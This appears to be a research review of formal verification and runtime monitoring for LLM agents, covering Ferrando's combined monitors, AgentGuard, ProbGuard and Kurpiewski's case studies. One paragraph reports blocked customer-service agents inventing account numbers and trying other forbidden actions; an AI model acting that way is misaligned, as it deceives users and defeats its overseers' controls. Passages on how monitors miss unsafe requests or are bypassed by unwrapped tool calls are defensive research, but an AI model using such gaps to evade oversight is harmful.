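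The model does not cover the content of the work. An agent can send the label "approved" on the correct channel at the correct time even if the paper is full of errors.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies that did not include TraceFix, reached more pessimistic findings. None of the studies demonstrated model checking at the scale of realistic long tasks, such as software repairs that may take hundreds of actions. The verified systems handled plans of 5 to 30 actions. TraceFix's millions of states do not contradict this finding because of its limited scope. The states describe how agents take turns and pass messages, and the model leaves out the calls to the tools that do the actual work. The review also found that its two studies of multi-agent verification merged the whole team into a single automaton, and that neither used ATL.

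Dantas and colleagues consider translating requirements into formal language the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote planning problems with valid syntax 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of them had the intended meaning. Current models may do much better, but the checker cannot catch the translation errors that remain. TraceFix avoids part of this problem by checking the same general properties in every task, but the language model still writes the program that TLC checks.

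### Monitoring what agents do

When an agent makes up its plan as it goes, there is no finished protocol to check in advance, so engineers rely on monitors. In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, Ferrando (2026) argues that a single monitoring formalism is not enough, and he connects several to the same run. In the main example, an agent responds to a security incident by collecting diagnostics, saving a checkpoint, making a repair and sending a report. One monitor uses temporal logic to allow the repair only if a person approved it within the last six steps and the agent saved a checkpoint within the last three. The other is an ordinary program that inspects the report's text and destination.

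Ferrando tested the two monitors on scripted runs with 34 tool requests, six of them unsafe. Each monitor alone let two unsafe requests through, but together they stopped all six, and neither blocked a safe request. The temporal monitor missed a report to a forbidden address and a secret that someone had labelled harmless. The program that inspects reports missed requests whose approvals were absent or outdated.

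The paper also states that a monitor has enough information exactly when any two histories that look the same to it have the same correct verdict. Uniform strategies meet a similar condition, since an agent can't react to a difference it doesn't observe either. In one test, a person approved a report about incident A and the agent then sent one about incident B. When Ferrando removed the incident numbers from the monitor's view, it let the unsafe report through. When the monitor could observe only the reporting tool and not the approvals, it blocked both legitimate reports.

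To prevent harm rather than just record it, a monitor must also be able to hold back every action that has an effect, and no other action may take effect between the check and the release. The monitor must reject every unsafe request, and its rejection must actually stop the action. A single tool call that bypasses the wrapper breaks the guarantee. Ferrando's evidence comes mostly from scripts, plus four runs with a small language model. It shows that the monitors work together, but not how often they would stop a real agent from doing damage. The tests also ran one request at a time, whereas agents in a team usually act concurrently.

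Blocking bad actions does not ensure that the task gets done. In an experiment described by Dantas and colleagues, a safety layer stopped up to 94% of customer-service agents' unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Blocked agents invented account numbers and tried other forbidden actions. These results come from a single study of two open-weight models, so the exact figures may not apply to other agents.

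When agents represent different parties, a monitor can also check the form of their negotiation. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) check each message against the rules of a bargaining protocol before the other party receives it, which takes much less computation than model checking. They also found that an agent may not follow a strategy even when it is provably the best one. In auctions designed so that bidding one's true valuation is always the best strategy, one language model did so in all 30 trials and another in only one of 30, though its bids were close to its valuation.

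### Models learned from the agent's behaviour

A monitor can also try to predict problems. Nobody has a formal model of how a language-model agent chooses its next step, but a program can estimate one from recorded runs and pass it to a probabilistic model checker.

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) models and checks an agent's behavior while the agent works. A developer defines a few states, such as "collecting information" and "trying a fix", and the program counts which tools the agent uses in each state and what happens next. From these counts, it builds a Markov decision process, a model in which the agent chooses actions and chance determines their results. The model checker Storm then computes quantities such as the probability that the agent eventually repairs a bug.

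Koohestani demonstrates the idea on RepairAgent, a program that fixes software bugs, and interprets the maximum probability of success as the likelihood of a fix. But the agent would reach this maximum only if it always picked the best tool for the situation. In the example, RepairAgent follows a hypothesis with one kind of search 75% of the time and another kind 25% of the time, regardless of which is better. The computed maximum is an upper limit in the learned model, and the agent may do considerably worse.

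*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) instead learns the model before deployment. Experts choose yes-or-no facts, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen", and each combination of their values is a state. The program estimates the probability of each transition between states from its frequency in recorded runs. It adds one to the count of every plausible transition so that unseen ones do not get probability zero. The result is a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one and on chance.

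As the agent runs, the model checker PRISM computes the probability that the run will stay safe. If this falls below a threshold, for instance to 0.86 when the threshold is 0.9, the monitor adds a warning to the agent's prompt or stops the agent. On simulated household tasks, warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent completed 80% as many tasks as without the monitor. The strictest setting, which stops the agent, reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than with warnings. In seven scenarios with self-driving software that uses no language model, a warning preceded every violation. At the most lenient threshold shown, warnings came between a hundredth of a second and almost 16 seconds before the violation.

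The formal guarantee is "probably approximately correct", meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, the computed chance of staying safe is within ε of the true one. It requires enough visits to every state, and the required number contains the factor (1.1 × B)², where B measures how much small errors in single transitions can add up over a run. For driving, B is between 10^7 and 10^8, so the factor exceeds 100 trillion. Wang and colleagues used 30 runs per scenario, which they say is far too few to certify the model. Their driving results are evidence that the warnings can be useful, but the guarantee does not apply to them. For such cases they propose a weaker guarantee that covers only the monitored property and needs far fewer samples.

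More data would not fix a badly chosen set of states. Suppose the agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. If the states record the stove and the agent's location but not the time, a one-minute absence and a nine-minute absence are the same state. The guarantee compares the learned chain with a true chain over the same states, but no such chain describes this agent correctly, because the risk depends on how long the agent has been away. The problem is worse for a language-model agent, because its next action can depend on anything in its conversation so far.

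The agent must also behave after deployment as it did in the recorded runs. An update to the language model or a new kind of task can change the probabilities. The monitor's warnings are also meant to change them, so the learned chain may no longer describe the agent after a warning.

In a team, the recorded behaviour of one agent also reflects how the others acted. If an opponent changes tactics, the old frequencies no longer apply, so a learned chain cannot show that a coalition succeeds whatever the others do. Koohestani leaves analysing several agents to future work and suggests stochastic games, which represent each agent's choices separately.

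*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) avoids a different assumption, that errors occur independently. It computes upper bounds on the probability that an agent violates a security policy, and the bounds hold however the errors are correlated. Suppose a secret leaks only if two detectors both miss it, and each misses 1% of secrets. The probability of a leak is 0.01% if their errors are independent but 1% if they miss the same secrets, so a sound bound must be at least 1%. The bound holds only if each detector's error rate is correct for the messages the agent actually sends.

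## How large and how realistic the verified systems have been

Researchers who say that a method works on more than toy examples could mean any of four things:

- The model has many global states.
- The system has many agents.
- The coalition has many uniform strategies to choose from.
- The model closely matches a system that people use.

A system can be large by one of these measures and small by another. In his dissertation, Kurpiewski models an election with two voters and two candidates. The model has 9,651 states if the system waits one step for votes and one for reports of coercion, and 596,577 if it waits up to four steps for each. His local model, which covers a single voter, is no larger when the election has 50 voters than when it has two.

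The number of states is also a poor guide to running time. In the tests by Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, an older tool took far longer on the scheduler, with 257 states, than their own tool took on the counter, with over three million. Kurpiewski's tables list states and times but not the number of strategies.

### The Selene voting protocol

Selene is an electronic voting protocol from 2016. After the election, the authorities publish every vote in plain text next to a tracking number. Each voter then privately learns her own number and can check her vote. A voter under pressure can ask for a false number that points to a vote for the coercer's candidate, and show him that one instead.

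Kurpiewski models the voters, one coercer, the system that hands out the numbers, and a clock. He leaves out all the cryptography. Four formulas describe what the coercer can find out. The weakest claims that if everyone he pressured disobeyed, he will know that somebody did. The strongest claims that if anyone disobeyed, he will be able to identify at least one of them. The last two columns show how many of the four questions each method settled, with a two-hour limit:

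| Voters | Candidates | Voters he can pressure | Waiting steps | States | Bounds | MCMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 427 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 16,777 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 22,365 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 331,441 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 596,577 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 281,968 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 146,001 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | out of memory | – | – |

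The bounds settled 10 of 28 questions and MCMAS settled 8 others, for a total of 18. This is weaker evidence for combining methods than the total suggests, because all of MCMAS's answers concern elections with a single candidate. According to the model's description, every voter must eventually vote, so nobody in those elections can disobey and the formulas should be true as soon as voting ends. On the 12 questions with a real choice of candidate, the bounds settled six and MCMAS none. The bounds were fast, taking about 70 seconds for the largest model, including the time to build it.

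With two candidates, the strongest claim was false in all three models that fit in memory. The three weaker claims were true when the coercer could pressure both voters in a two-voter election. His strategy is to tell both to vote for candidate 1. If neither does, the published results contain no vote for candidate 1, so he knows that both disobeyed.

This attack depends on the election being tiny. With thousands of voters, somebody would almost certainly vote for candidate 1 anyway. Kurpiewski also counted the final states in which the coercer can identify a disobedient voter. They made up at least 25% of the final states with two voters and two candidates, and at least 12% in a larger model. The table labels the larger model as another two-voter election, but its number of states, 281,968, matches that of the three-voter model. Both percentages are lower bounds, so the comparison is only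 suggestive, but it fits the idea that voters are safer when there are more of them.

Selene is closer to practical use than most benchmarks. *Towards end-to-end verifiable online voting* (2019) describes an implementation and its trials in real elections. The implementation's developers had to refine the specification and depart from the original protocol in places. Kurpiewski's results don't cover those changes or any flaw in the cryptography.

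### Factory robots and drones

Kurpiewski's factory has a floor of 36 squares, two machines and two robots. One machine needs parts from the other. A robot carries one item at a time, and robots that collide are permanently stuck. The questions are whether the robots can get each machine to make a given number of items, whether they can do so without an uncollected item ever blocking a machine, and whether they can do so without running out of energy.

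The bounds settled all 11 questions in the tables for these goals, each in under nine seconds. The largest model had 198,762 states. The full-information check gave the same answer every time, so what the robots couldn't see never affected the result.

Some of the answers would be useful to a factory designer. With a target of three items per machine, the robots could not avoid blocking a machine until Kurpiewski added a storage area. With one charging station, the robots needed at least six units of starting energy. In a smaller factory with three robots, an attacker had to hijack two of them to stop production, but only one if the robots needed recharging.

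Kurpiewski says that real fleets of this kind have 4 to 20 robots. His text mentions experiments with up to four, but his tables report results for no more than three. Adding realistic detail also makes the model grow quickly. Giving the two robots limited energy raised the number of states from 3,581 to 28,667, and adding a charging station raised it to 48,426.

The drone case started from a plan to measure air pollution in Kraków. Each drone has a limited battery, the wind can blow it off course, and it can't tell some locations apart. Kurpiewski treats pollution as constant during a flight and justifies this by limiting flights to 30 minutes.

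The fixpoint bounds were inconclusive in every drone experiment that used them. DominoDFS found a strategy in 90% of runs on a model with 330 states, but reached its 90-second time limit on one with 10,648. That limit is too short to show what the method could do overnight. Repairing a full-information strategy produced a uniform strategy in 60% of runs on both models. For two drones, it succeeded in 60% of runs on a model with 667 states and 40% on one with 31,122. Kurpiewski mentions state explosion with more than ten drones, but no table has results for more than two.

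### AI assistants under attack

The dissertation's largest models describe "social explainable AI", a proposal to give everyone a personal AI assistant that learns from its owner's data and exchanges what it learns with other assistants. *Towards Modelling and Verification of Social Explainable AI* (Kurpiewski, Jamroga and Sidoruk, 2023) first reported the study and called its results preliminary. The proposal was also at an early stage, so there was little to compare the model with.

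Each assistant collects data, trains a machine-learning model and passes it to the next assistant in a ring. The verified model replaces the learning algorithm with counters for the amount of data, the amount of training and the quality of the result, which ranges from 0 to 2. An intruder either intercepts messages or poses as an assistant and lies about its quality. One formula states that the intruder can keep quality at or below a threshold k for every honest assistant, and the other states that it can do so for at least one.

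All 14 answers were conclusive. The claim about every assistant was always false, and the claim about at least one assistant was always true. The largest model checked had five agents and 93.6 million states. Building it took 2.2 hours, and checking each formula took about 7.2 hours. The model with six agents exceeded the eight-hour limit.

Kurpiewski calls this a notable accomplishment because the verification problem is NP-hard. But that hardness comes from the number of strategies, and the impersonator has very few. It has a real choice only when it sets its quality to 0, 1 or 2. Even if that choice can depend on the last value it set, there are only 3³ = 27 memoryless strategies, and a program could test each with an ordinary temporal check.

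The published program also appears to contain a mistake. An assistant that collects the right amount of data gets a data score of 2, and each round of training adds that score to its training total. But a total of 2 already counts as overtrained, which lowers the model's quality. An assistant that starts the data phase and collects nothing gets a score of 1, and one round of training then improves its model. As written, the program lets training improve quality only in this second case.

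It is also unclear whether the intruder causes the harm. According to the text, merging two models gives the higher of the two qualities, so a bad model can't lower the quality of the assistant that accepts it. The experiments do not test the same formula for the empty coalition, which would show whether some assistant stays below the threshold anyway. The printed formula also covers agents 1 to n, while the impersonator in the published code is agent 2. If the impersonator counts as one of those agents, it can make the second claim true by setting its own quality to 0.

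### The claim about millions of states

The dissertation's abstract says that the approach verified models with millions of states in numerous instances, and that exact methods could not have done so. The four case studies compare like this:

| Case | Largest model in the main results | Agents in it | Settled by the bounds | Where the tools stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene | 596,577 states | 2 voters, 1 coercer | 10 of 28 | out of memory with 4 voters and 2 candidates |
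| Factory | 198,762 states | 2 robots, 2 machines | 11 of 11 | out of memory, at an unstated size |
| Drones | 31,122 states | 2 drones | none | DominoDFS reached 90 seconds on 10,648 states |
| AI assistants | 93,581,930 states | 5 agents | 14 of 14 | eight-hour limit with 6 agents |

The claim is true of the AI assistants and the bridge deals, but no Selene, factory or drone model reached a million states. MCMAS timed out on far smaller bridge deals, which is good evidence that the exact tool would have failed on the larger ones. For the assistants, Kurpiewski did not report running an exact tool. He also credits the method with "nearly a billion transitions", but the largest number in the table is 624 million.

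### How good the evidence is

These case studies provide less evidence about combined verification than their number suggests. The Selene, factory and assistant results test only one combination, a lower bound with an upper bound. Kurpiewski recommends computing the bounds first and then running DominoDFS, but he doesn't report how many more questions this sequence settles than either method alone. An ablation, which removes one component at a time and measures what is lost, would show this.

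Results on random models depend heavily on how the models are generated. Kurpiewski tested strategy repair on random models with 1,000 states. Every repaired strategy was uniform when the groups of indistinguishable states grew with the logarithm of the model's size, but only 10% were when the groups grew in proportion to its size. These figures are little help in predicting results for a real system unless we know which kind of model it resembles.

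Scaling a benchmark by one parameter has a similar weakness, because a method may do well on it thanks to a regularity that real systems lack. For example, lengthening Selene's waiting time adds states but no voters, and the extra voters in the simple voting model never interact with each other.

Tool builders usually choose their own tests. Groups do reuse some of each other's benchmarks, and Kurpiewski took Castles and TianJi from other researchers' work. But his time limits range from 90 seconds for drones to 48 hours for bridge. A shared set of problems, with known answers and one time limit, would make failures as visible as successes.

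The results mostly leave out modelling effort. Kurpiewski says that someone who knows the domain typically has to write the model by hand, and he considers the model's precision about as important as the algorithm. For the factory, he used a small language that generates the model from a floor plan and a list of machines, which should make each new variant quick to model. He doesn't say how many hours any of the models took.

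Writing the formula is also error-prone. In one of Kurpiewski's examples, the formula should express that a voter can check her vote on the public board. The first version requires that she can eventually reach either a successful check or an error report, so she can satisfy it by reporting an error without looking at the board. The corrected version requires the check itself to succeed or fail.

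Some of this criticism has good answers. Games and random models are easy to scale and explain, so they are reasonable for comparing algorithms before anyone spends months on a real protocol. Small models can also expose real flaws. The deadlock that Xia and colleagues found involved only seven agents, and the lock that Hinrichs and colleagues studied already fails with three processes.

A flaw found in a small model also exists in larger systems if the additional agents can avoid interfering with it. In Selene the additional voters can't, because their published votes help hide a voter who disobeys a coercer. Without a proven cutoff, small models are therefore better for finding flaws than for certifying that there are none.

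### VITAMIN and use outside research groups

VITAMIN, the checker that Aruta and colleagues paired with a language model, is an attempt to make such tools easier to use and extend. Ferrando and Malvone's *VITAMIN* (2024) describes a design that keeps models, logics and checking algorithms in separate modules, so a developer can add a logic without changing the rest. They listed nine supported logics later that year. *A Timed Obstruction Logic for Dynamic Game Models* (2025) lists twelve and reports that its timed logic was more straightforward to add to VITAMIN than to MCMAS or STV.

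VITAMIN runs in a browser. Experts can upload a model, while beginners answer questions about the number of agents and states, the available actions and the transitions. The published example has two agents and four states. Even the smallest Selene model has 427 states, which would be very tedious to enter by answering questions, so this method seems better suited to learning than to verifying a real protocol.

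The design also lets the program choose the checking method. As an illustration, Ferrando and Malvone suggest listing states explicitly for models with fewer than 50 states, using a symbolic method for those with fewer than 100, and abstracting anything larger. They give no benchmarks, arguing that a comparison would be meaningless because VITAMIN could incorporate any rival technique. This is a fair point about the architecture, but users still need to know how fast the current modules are. The modules' source code was not public in 2024, so outsiders could run them but not inspect them.

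Ferrando and Malvone have since demonstrated the tool in *VITAMIN* (2025), discussed its design in *On the Usability and Extensibility of VITAMIN* (2026), and offered a tutorial for researchers and practitioners, *Don't Trust Your Agents, Verify Them* (2026). All three are by the tool's creators, so they can't replace a trial with new users or an independent comparison. The group behind STV is also trying to make its tools more accessible. *PSTV* (Kamiński, Jamroga and Kurpiewski, 2026) presents a checker for probabilistic models that needs no installation.

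Gu's quarry planner is closer to industry, with a test case from Volvo. Albayaydh and Zhao wrote in August 2026 that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet used model checking of strategic abilities to verify that language-model agents follow a protocol when negotiating with each other. They thought a full model check would be impractical at the scale and response times of a live system.
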